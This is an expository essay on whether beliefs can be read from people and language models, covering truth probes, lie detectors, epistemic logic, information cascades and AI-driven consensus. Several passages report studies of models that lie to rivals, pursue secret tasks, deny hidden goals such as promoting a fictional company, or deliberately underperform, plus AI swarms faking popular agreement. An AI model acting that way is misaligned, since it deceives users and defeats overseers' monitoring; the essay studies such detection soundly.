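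The defence is weaker when people make up an answer on the spot. In Graham's 2025 experiment, people's answers about the economy in general were more stable than their guesses about particular statistics. A guess that changes within weeks is unlikely to be a good guide to what someone will do next year.

Reports of political beliefs are even harder to interpret. Prior, Sood and Khanna suggested that people who hide an inconvenient fact in a survey may still take it into account when they vote. Malka and Adelman doubt this. They argue that loyalties drive political behaviour, and that reported beliefs are often interchangeable justifications for those loyalties, so people switch to another when one becomes hard to defend. If they are right, a reported belief could predict someone's vote very well because both reflect the same loyalty, yet correcting the belief would not change the vote.

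A false report can also predict behaviour. The Muscovite who kept quiet about Stalin's purges would have told any interviewer that they were justified, then applauded at meetings and voted as expected. His answer would have predicted his public behaviour almost perfectly, even though it misstated his belief.

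## Whether a machine's beliefs can be read from inside

The Muscovite could keep his doubts to himself because nobody could look inside his head, but a machine's owner can copy its memory, record every number it computes, and restart it from exactly the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, to find out what they believe. They doubt that methods designed for people, such as paying for accurate forecasts, would work, because a language model can't receive money and may not care about it.

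With this much access, a researcher can see everything in the machine, but still has to work out which of the numbers, if any, amount to a belief that the last train leaves at ten.

### Training and reading a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It revises these lists in a series of steps called layers, then uses the final list to calculate which token is likely to come next. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations rather than from the text.

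To make a truth probe, researchers collect sentences that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. For example, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 true statements and 800 false ones. The simplest probes multiply each activation *h* by a weight *w*, add up the results and a constant *b*, and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1:

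score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights until true sentences score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but suppose a model had only two, and training produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. A sentence with activations of 2 and 1 would have a total of 3 and a score of 0.95, while one with activations of −1 and 1 would have a total of −3 and a score of 0.05.

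A probe score of 0.95 measures only how much a sentence's activations resemble those of the true sentences used to train the probe, not how confident the model is that the sentence is true. A model that gives rain a 60% chance won't necessarily produce a score of 0.6.

### Four conditions for calling it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating what a probe finds as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

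Accuracy means that the beliefs read from the model should mostly be true on subjects it can be expected to know about. Otherwise they could hardly help explain why the model performs so well. But other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that scored well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

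Coherence means that the readings should be consistent with one another. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it is not, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues built an early method around coherence, and it too failed on negated sentences. The beliefs of most Westerners are also fairly coherent, so coherence alone cannot show whether a reading reflects those beliefs or the model's own.

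Uniformity means that the same way of reading the activations should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Without it, nobody could trust a probe where the right answers are unknown, which is where it would be most useful. Early evidence was discouraging, as Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false sometimes differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement, since a model might represent truth in a piecemeal way that is too hard for people to read.

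Use means that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose it recommends the umbrella, and researchers then alter its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they resemble those of a false sentence. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Nobody can do this experiment on a person. Even with models, it is often unclear how a change in belief should affect what the model does. A model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them would both benefit from true beliefs, but would use them differently.

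The accuracy condition makes false beliefs hard to find. Researchers choose a probe because its readings match the facts, so when it marks a false sentence as true, either the model or the probe may be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting with true beliefs and looking for false ones once a method has proved reliable.

### Truth or the expected answer

A later experiment shows how easily researchers can misread a probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, told language models a secret value, either 0 or 1, and rewarded them for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival:

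| Listener | Secret value | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

One model learned to lie to rivals every time. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the secret value using only the model's conversations with allies, then tested it on the model's conversations with rivals. A common measure of success, here called ranking accuracy, takes one random example from each of two groups and records how often the probe gives the right one the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. This probe was right 0.6% of the time, so it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order.

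A probe trained on conversations with both listeners reached 100% on the same activations, so the secret value was present even when the model lied, though the first probe's result suggested otherwise. The first probe was trained only on conversations with allies, where the true value and the expected answer are identical, so it could have learned to read either one. More conversations with allies would not have shown which, just as more bets on recovery would not have revealed the wife's credence. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

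Jayabahu claims only that the truth can be decoded from the activations. The secret value was written in the prompt, so the probe may have been reading a copy that the model retained but neither believed nor used.

Sturgeon and colleagues found a related ambiguity in models playing historical characters. Darwin's contemporaries believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and a model playing Darwin may say so too, whether or not it believes it. The researchers used a scale on which 0 was a model's average score for false statements and 1 was its average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers written in character made it identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The trained model defended those beliefs only 14% of the time when the researchers replied that many experts disagreed.

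A more intensive kind of character training raised the probe scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the beliefs 62% of the time. Training that made the model broadly malicious raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, but the model defended false claims slightly less often, 56% of the time. The comparison is rough because the claims differed, but the probe scores suggest that the malicious training changed the model's beliefs more, while the rates of defending claims suggest that the character training did. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probes may be tracking something like how likely a statement is to appear in text.

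### The best results so far

Probes have improved a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, about half of which contained statements the model had reason to know were false. Their best probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

The researchers tested these probes on AI agents doing an ordinary task for a user while secretly pursuing another. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in the answer themselves, and read the agent's activations. In one set of tests, the best probe had a ranking accuracy of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. At that limit, a probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more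 of the steps towards the secret task than a monitor built on another powerful language model. Probes also take much less compute to run.

Published detection rates have not always been replicated. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. With the discrepancy corrected, the probe caught 73% of lies.

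Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that they will help catch misbehaviour, alongside other tools. A probe can do this without reading beliefs, as long as it picks up something that tends to accompany misbehaviour. The results on agents with secret tasks support this hope. The stronger hope is that researchers will be able to say, for example, that they are 95% sure a model does not believe it has a certain goal. To assess this hope, researchers need to know what the model really believed.

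### The need for examples with a known belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, think this is the main obstacle. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that nobody can test a deception detector without examples known to be honest or deceptive. To label an example, researchers have to know what the model believed and was trying to do. If they could easily establish that, they would hardly need the detector. Smith and colleagues describe several ways the labels can be wrong.

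Behavior that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play may have tricked its owner into thinking it needed the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise be reacting only to the name.

The model may also be treating the situation as fiction. In one published test, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's model Gemini said they were, and added stage directions about its posture and steady gaze. The test counts this as a lie, but an actor who speaks the same line isn't lying. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

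Finally, a prompt meant to make a model lie may change what it believes instead. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. This did not happen when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. Someone who knew that Gemini normally gives its real name would label the claim a lie, but Smith and colleagues think it was probably sincere.

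Animals' beliefs are also hard to identify, but an observer can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. In conversation, models also do little except talk, so there may be no separate action to compare with their words. When a model contradicts itself, it can be unclear which statement to treat as its belief.

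Even perfect labels would not guarantee a working probe, because a probe can generalise only if deception leaves a similar trace each time. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a tactic that a chess program often plays. Opponents can recognise the tactic, but the program may find it through a fresh search on every move and contain nothing that corresponds to it.

They leave open the possibility of deception detectors. They point out that scientists can identify strategic deception in intelligent animals, and they expect better test cases to make progress possible.

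### Building models with known beliefs

One reply is to build better test cases by training beliefs into models. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models, some of which believe that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked.

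To check for the belief, they read the reasoning these models write before answering and kept only examples where the belief appeared in it. They also tested for it indirectly. When someone asked one model to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", although the request didn't give the user's gender. Across a set of such questions, the models based on the newer of two Qwen versions behaved as though they held the intended belief 78% of the time.

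The probes did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy fell from 85% to 52% for one kind of probe and from 81% to 65% for another.

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie. More generally, proving that a model holds a hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies that somebody can already detect in at least some setting. Those lies may be easier to detect than others.

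Smith and colleagues note that labels based on written reasoning also treat a deception as honesty whenever the model does not write it down, so a detector that misses every such deception could still get a perfect score. Written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of what models believe because, as Hollinsworth and colleagues point out, models can do more and more without it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the labelling problem by giving up on deception, which involves intentions, and looking only for statements that a model believes to be false. They accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

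- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a test result that the model has just received.
- The model says it when nothing is at stake, and says the opposite only under some pressure or incentive.
- The model has learned to predict training texts that it could not have predicted well without taking it to be true.

Their training data rely almost entirely on the first kind and on well-known facts, because those labels are the same for any competent model. The earlier objections still apply to the other two, since pressure might change a model's belief as well as its answer, and a model may learn to repeat a claim without believing it.

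The probes nevertheless worked in cases where the final answers would give a reader no evidence. Two versions of a model both denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the denials with a ranking accuracy of 99.5%. The researchers also tested one model of their own and seven built by Cooney and colleagues. Ranking accuracy was above 90% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for the two with secret beliefs about gender, and 63% for one that deliberately does badly at maths.

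Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the last model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. Once they included an example of its bad maths in the conversation, the figure rose to 93%. Their explanation is plausible, and they checked it with another method of reading activations. But if a probe's failure can count as evidence that the belief was missing, hardly any result can count against the probe.

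The model that the researchers built themselves raises the question of whose belief a probe reads. When the prompt describes the user as a business customer, the model recommends a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and denies doing so, but it behaves normally with free-tier users. The probe detected 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms. When free-tier users asked about the goal of recommending Bird Labs, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free-tier users might be said to believe it has no such goal. If so, complete access to a model does not settle how many believers there are in it.

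Asking the model also worked about as well as probing it. The researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "No" and "Yes". Across the eight models, this measure had a median ranking accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

### Judging without looking inside

Some researchers avoid the question of belief. *DecepEval (2026)*, a test for AI agents that write code, counts a report as deceptive only if the agent had seen evidence against it, such as a failed test, and left it out or contradicted it in a way that could mislead the reader. *AgentDecept (2026)* also judges what an agent reports, not what it intended. This is a sensible way to check whether an agent has described its work honestly, but it doesn't help with a denial like the one about Bird Labs, where the evidence is in the model's training, not in the conversation.

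Others infer beliefs from behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which involved patients who might have chronic kidney disease. For each case they asked 16 different questions, such as how likely the disease was, whether to test for it, and whether to accept a bet at certain odds. They then tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case by a single number, its degree of belief. For the most capable models, the number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking them correctly roughly 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

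On Dennett's view of belief, that is good evidence that these models have beliefs. It also weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 doubts about finding stable beliefs in models from behaviour alone. But these tests gave the models no reason to hide what they thought. A model that lied as consistently as the Muscovite would also be predictable, and the inferred number would describe the belief it was pretending to have.

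### Beliefs in a text file

Many AI agents also keep notes in ordinary sentences, which anyone with access can read without a probe. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an AI coding assistant in control of bodies on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task. Every hour, they reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation but kept its files. The language model never changed, so whatever an agent had learned had to be in the files.

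Afterwards, the researchers set the agents tasks such as building the tallest possible tower. Agent 7 did badly. It had falsely noted that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this from a copy of the agent and compared the copy with the original over five attempts each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. The researchers also deleted a true belief from Agent 2, which had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks. The average number of towers it built in another task then fell from six to two, while its scores on the remaining tasks did not change significantly.

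Whether the sentence about placing blocks was itself the false belief, or only one cause of what the agent did, depends on how belief is defined. Perlis defines a belief as a piece of data that an agent can use in its reasoning. The sentence fits that definition, and there is unusually direct evidence that the agent used it, because deleting it changed the agent's behaviour. Ma and Valton put more weight on what a belief does. They compare it to a hard drive, which may store data on metal platters or silicon chips but counts as a hard drive because of what it does for the computer. By that standard, a sentence in a file that the agent never opens is not a belief. If the agent reads the sentence and acts on it, the belief consists of the sentence together with whatever makes the agent rely on it.

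Another agent's history supports treating the text as one cause among several. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed, but it later tried anyway, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the highest point on the island. Taken at face value, its notes showed certainty, but an agent that was certain would have had little reason to try. With agent 7, the researchers removed a false sentence without adding a true one, so the agent still had to work out how to build a tower. It did so using general knowledge it had never written down.

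For someone who only wants to repair the damage, it may be enough that the text is a cause. Even then, reading the file does not show which entries are false. Cloos and colleagues could recognise agent 7's mistake because they had built the island. But six agents discovered something the designers had not known, that a block flies much higher if thrown in the middle of a jump. Someone who deleted every note that conflicted with the designers' understanding might have deleted that one.

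Missing knowledge is even harder to spot. Agent 12 never wrote down how to jump onto a platform, and never stood on one. Its notes on the subject contained no false sentences, and only a comparison with what the other agents wrote reveals the gap.

### Scanning people

Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan used to try to tell whether a person believes a claim they are thinking about. Brain scans are more limited than probes. The most common kind, functional MRI, tracks changes in blood flow, which give a blurred and delayed picture of what large groups of neurons are doing. Scans can reveal something about what a person is seeing or hearing, but researchers cannot record every neuron, return a brain to an earlier state to ask a different question, or edit one belief to see what changes.

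Decoding beliefs from brain scans also raises much the same labelling problem. To train a decoder, researchers need scans of people whose beliefs they already know, and they usually learn those beliefs by asking. A decoder trained on people who answer honestly may fail on someone who is hiding something, as Jayabahu's first probe failed with rivals.

Like questionnaires, both methods depend on somebody raising the right subject. A scan of the cake's owner talking on the phone would show activity related to the call, not everything the owner believes. A truth probe scores a particular sentence as the model processes it, and Hollinsworth and colleagues had to add a question before reading the activations.

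## Hidden beliefs among many agents

The flatmate may confess, buy another cake or say nothing, depending partly on what they think the owner expects to find. A belief about what another agent believes is a higher-order belief. It is as hidden as any other belief, and it can be false even when everyone has true beliefs about what is in the fridge.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, describes such cases using possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things might be, including what everybody believes. Under the standard definition, an agent believes a claim if the claim is true in every world the agent considers possible (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*).

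Three worlds are enough for the cake:

| World | The cake is | Worlds the owner considers possible | Worlds the flatmate considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | gone | only B | only A |
| B | in the fridge | only B | only B |
| C | gone | only C | only A |

At four o'clock, A is the actual world. The owner considers only B possible, and in B the cake is in the fridge, so the owner believes it is there. The flatmate considers only A possible, and in A the owner has this belief, so the flatmate correctly believes that the owner thinks the cake is in the fridge.

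Now suppose that the owner looks in the fridge at five while the flatmate is out and guesses what happened. The actual world is now C. Both of them know that the cake is gone, but the flatmate still considers only A possible and so wrongly believes that the owner expects cake. Asking each of them whether any cake is left would not reveal this mistake. The owner believes that the flatmate thinks the owner still expects cake, and could make the flatmate uncomfortable by suggesting dessert.

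The depth of a belief is the number of beliefs nested in it, so the owner's last belief has a depth of three. If we leave out beliefs about one's own beliefs, *n* agents have *n* × (*n* − 1)^(*d* − 1) beliefs of depth *d* about a single fact:

| Agents | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 7,290 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 980,100 | 97,029,900 |

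Few of these beliefs matter in practice. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, whose planning programs slow down as depth increases, expect many of the interesting cases to be shallow. Observers can fill in most of the table by assuming that everyone noticed what happened in plain sight and knows that the others did too. But that assumption fails when someone looks in the fridge unseen. Some recent systems don't model higher-order beliefs at all. *EpiAgent* (2026), a method for training language models to bargain and play a simple form of poker, has each player guess the others' private information from their moves, but leaves beliefs about beliefs to future work.

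Higher-order beliefs make it possible to deceive people with the truth. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the party game Werewolf, in which villagers try to vote out the wolves hidden among them. A wolf accuses its own partner. The villagers vote the partner out, see that the accusation was true, and conclude that the accuser must be on their side. A perfect lie detector would not have flagged the accusation. To detect the deception, an observer would have to work out what the wolf expected the villagers to conclude about its own loyalty.

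### Agents who draw every conclusion

The possible-worlds model unrealistically assumes that agents believe everything their beliefs imply, an assumption called logical omniscience. A claim's consequences are true in every world where the claim is true, so any agent in the model who believes the claim also believes its consequences. For example, an agent who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win.

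Real people miss much simpler conclusions. Suppose the owner notices the cake box in the recycling and knows that the flatmate only throws a box away when it is empty, but is on the phone and never connects the two facts. In the model, the owner now believes that the cake is gone. In reality, the owner still believes there is cake and will go to the fridge for it after dinner.

This matters when a machine uses such a model to decide what people need to be told. Suppose an assistant told a traveller last week that the last train on public holidays leaves at ten, and has now told them that today is a public holiday. The model implies that the traveller knows today's last train leaves at ten, so the assistant would see no need to warn them.

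The usual version of the logic also rules out contradictory beliefs. Without that rule, a person with contradictory beliefs would consider no world possible, and so would count as believing everything. The agents in the model assume that the others are perfect reasoners, so the errors carry over to their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The model is still useful for working out what somebody could conclude from what they have been told, but a cautious observer should infer no more than that from it.

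### How a sensible crowd goes wrong

Even people who reason perfectly can mislead one another if they see only each other's actions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who choose one after another whether to adopt something new. Each has some private evidence and sees every earlier choice, but not the evidence behind it. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to follow the earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests.

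Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new operation, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each doctor's private evidence is right two times in three. A doctor who finds the two options equally good tosses a coin.

Ann goes first and follows her own evidence, so Bob can tell from her choice what it was. If Bob's evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. When the operation really is better, the first two choices have these probabilities:

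| First two choices | How they can come about | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 2/3 × 2/3, plus 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 | 5/9 |
| Both reject | 1/3 × 1/3, plus 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 | 2/9 |
| One adopts, one rejects | 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, plus 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 | 2/9 |

Carol decides third. If Ann and Bob have both adopted the operation, she knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Even if her own evidence is unfavourable, her credence that the operation is better is 5/9, so she adopts it. Because she would adopt it whatever her evidence, the next doctor can learn nothing about her evidence from her choice. That doctor is therefore in the same position as Carol was, and so is every doctor after.

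A cascade therefore starts after two choices with probability 7/9. If Ann and Bob disagree, their evidence cancels out and Carol chooses as though she were first. Whichever pair of choices starts the cascade, it is wrong with probability 2/7, so the crowd ends up wrong about 29% of the time. A doctor who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching thousands of colleagues hardly helps.

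If the doctors could see one another's evidence, the risk of error would shrink towards zero as the number of doctors grew. Following the majority of 11 pieces of evidence would lead to the wrong choice 12% of the time, and following the majority of 101 would do so only about 0.03% of the time. Together the doctors have more than enough evidence, but most of it stays private.

A hundred doctors in a cascade also look more certain than they are. Those with unfavourable evidence have a credence of 5/9 that the operation is better, and those with favourable evidence have a credence of 5/6, but they all choose it. An outsider who treated each choice as independent evidence would be almost certain that the operation was better, although the choices justify odds of only five to two.

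Cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. One published finding that went against the crowd, even if it were only as reliable as a single doctor's evidence, would be enough to make the next doctor's private evidence count again. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that cascades do not normally form when people can adjust their actions slightly to fit their evidence, as doctors could if they each published a credence. It also mentions that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not just follow their seniors. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) shows that a crowd can avoid wrong cascades if people occasionally act on their private evidence alone. The people who do this take some risk, but they help those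 who come later.

Giving everyone better information can make the crowd less accurate. Suppose all the doctors first consult the same chatbot, which is right just over two-thirds of the time. Each doctor does best to follow it, so their choices never reveal their own evidence. The crowd is then right about 67% of the time, compared with 71% without the chatbot.

Similar things happen to real people, though less neatly than to Ann and Bob. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. They also cite an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the markets had quite different hits.

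### When everyone conceals the same opinion

Carol follows the crowd because its behaviour has given her a reason to. People may also go along with something they privately reject because they believe everyone else supports it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) summarises the research on people. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students overestimated how comfortable other students were with heavy drinking. Many were privately uneasy, but each saw the others drinking cheerfully and assumed they were sincere. Their mistake was a higher-order belief, a belief about what others believed, rather than a belief about drinking or their own feelings. By hiding their unease, they each helped to sustain this mistake in the others.

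A private poll can detect pluralistic ignorance by asking people both what they think and what they expect others to think. Telling people the results can end pluralistic ignorance. YS cites studies in which behaviour changed quickly after researchers revealed what most people privately believed.

How people learn the result may matter too. Suppose 16 of 20 colleagues dislike a rule that they must come to the office every day, and each of the 16 thinks nobody else does. If each gets a confidential letter with the true figure, they will learn that most of the others agree with them, but not whether the others know this too, so each may still expect silence at the next meeting. If someone reads out the figure at the meeting, everyone there will know that the others have heard it.

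Revealing opinions helps less when people have other reasons to hide them. The Muscovite who kept quiet about Stalin's purges may have guessed that his neighbours agreed with him, but speaking up would still have been dangerous.

YS also looked for pluralistic ignorance among AI agents, using simulated discussions of 100 rules and customs. In each discussion, YS instructed 16 of the 20 agents to oppose the rule privately and try to fit in, and told them that most others supported it. Across eight language models, 64% to 94% of these dissenters went along with the rule in public. YS then had one participant openly object and ask whether anyone else had doubts. This greatly increased open opposition in 48% of discussions with GPT-4o, and in at most 26% with each of the other seven models.

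These figures count neutral remarks as going along with the rule, although a check against human raters suggested that the scoring underestimated conformity overall. They are also weak evidence that the agents were ignorant of one another's views, because the instructions supplied both the private opinions and the false impression of what others thought. Without the instruction to fit in and the claim about the majority, conformity rates were still between 52% and 92%. But these agents may just have been polite, since the scoring measured only what they said about the rule, not what they believed about one another.

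### Manufactured consensus

Someone who fakes agreement can mislead anyone who treats it as evidence. Li and colleagues describe an online auction in which the seller controls a group of AI agents that keep bidding and posting excited comments. A real buyer sees what looks like strong demand from many strangers and concludes that the item must be valuable. That conclusion might be reasonable if the strangers were independent, but because one seller controls them all, their enthusiasm is not evidence of the item's value.

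Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about politics in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They describe networks of AI-controlled accounts that keep up separate identities, vary their wording and adapt to replies, so that a single operator can look like a broad popular movement. People who adjust their opinions to fit in with their peers would then move toward the operator's opinions. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and their main historical example is a reason to be cautious about predicting them. Russia's human-run Twitter campaign in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content.

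Experiments show that agreement among AI agents can affect what people report believing. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed a factual claim and a question of values in a group chat with three AI agents. Some participants faced disagreement from all three agents throughout, and others from only one. For a third group, one agent disagreed at first and the other two joined it one at a time.

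On factual claims, people who faced three opponents from the start changed their opinions sooner and more than people in the third group, by about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations. They also became confident faster than people who faced one opponent. In the third group, confidence rose later but ended higher than with one opponent, as though each agent that switched sides had added evidence. Effects on questions of values were smaller and less consistent.

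Three opponents can also make more arguments than one, so the number of voices may not explain the whole difference. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected them of working together, and became more attached to their original opinion.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents in groups that had to agree on how to describe an abstract shape. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the shape and then saw each other's descriptions. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final descriptions. When they made up three-quarters, the group converged about as strongly as an all-human group, but on the agents' way of describing the shape. People described a sitting rabbit, for example, while agents described triangles and squares. Participants reported agreeing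 less with agent-led descriptions, so here too, strong public agreement was a misleading sign of what people thought. However, the experiment concerned word choice, and low agreement with a description does not show that it was false.

### Errors that return as evidence

AI agents that work together often share notes, and an error in those notes can come to look well supported. Suppose a coding agent's upload fails once because of a network fault, and it records that the server rejects files over one megabyte. Another agent reads this, splits its files, and records that it did so because of the limit. A third agent then finds two entries that agree, although both come from the same failed upload. Li and colleagues warn that early errors can reappear this way as apparent corroboration.

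Carol was right to follow Ann and Bob, given what she could see. The third coding agent could have avoided counting one observation twice if the notes had recorded where each claim came from. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which false claims can spread through messages, agents' private memories and articles that other agents find by searching. Correcting one copy would leave the others in place.

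Groups of language models may also be worse than groups of people at recovering from a bad start. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the song experiment with populations of agents built on 13 models. When agents saw earlier recommendations, the gap between their choices and those agents made alone was much larger than the same gap for people in the original experiment. It was about nine times as large when agents saw only the counts, and four times as large when the songs were also listed in order of popularity. In 15 of 16 human markets, later choices moved closer to the songs people liked when choosing alone, but the agents' choices showed no such consistent correction.

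Hashemi and colleagues caution that the comparison is not matched, because the agents read lyrics and recommended songs, while people listened to music and downloaded it. More capable models also followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure on one measure, so newer models may do better.

Predicting some of this behaviour does not require reading the agents' beliefs. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that measurements of a single agent were enough to predict how far a post would spread through a simulated network. The measurements had to include how the agent responds when the accounts it follows have shared the post, so interviewing the agent on its own would not have been enough.

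### Simulated people and real ones

The most alarming results about coordinated agents come from simulations without people. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 rounds of political discussion among 200 language-model agents given the profiles of Reddit users. It then added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority.

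The effect depended heavily on the topic. The share of simulated users opposed to capitalism was 35.2% with the added agents and 2.0% without them, a difference of 33.2 percentage points. The difference was 12.5 points for abortion and only 0.5 for feminism. Some of the change in the abortion discussion lasted after the added agents left. When they left after 30 rounds, opposition at the end was still 5.5 points higher than without them, but when they left after 10 rounds, it was only 1 point higher.

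He and colleagues call these changes in belief, but they measured the position that each simulated user took in its posts. YS's agents went along with a majority in public even though they were instructed to disagree with it in private, so a change in posts may not reflect a change in what the agents would say when asked alone. If language models follow crowds more readily than people do, as the song experiment suggests, simulations that use them in place of people will tend to exaggerate how far a coordinated group could move real people. These simulations may also make opinion look too stable in other cases. YS's agents seldom spoke up after one of them objected, whereas human societies have sometimes changed very suddenly once people discovered how many others agreed with them.

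## Measuring changes in belief caused by AI

Researchers usually use a randomised trial to try to measure how much AI systems change what people believe. Chance decides who talks to the AI system or which version of it they get. Simulated crowds cannot show how much real people's beliefs change.

### Averages and individuals

Suppose some people talk to a chatbot about investing and then rate their agreement with the statement "High-risk investments are usually worthwhile" from 0 to 100. The chatbot's effect on one person's rating is the rating they give minus the rating they would have given without the conversation. Nobody can observe both ratings for the same person.

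A trial gets around this because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages:

average(*with* − *without*) = average(*with*) − average(*without*)

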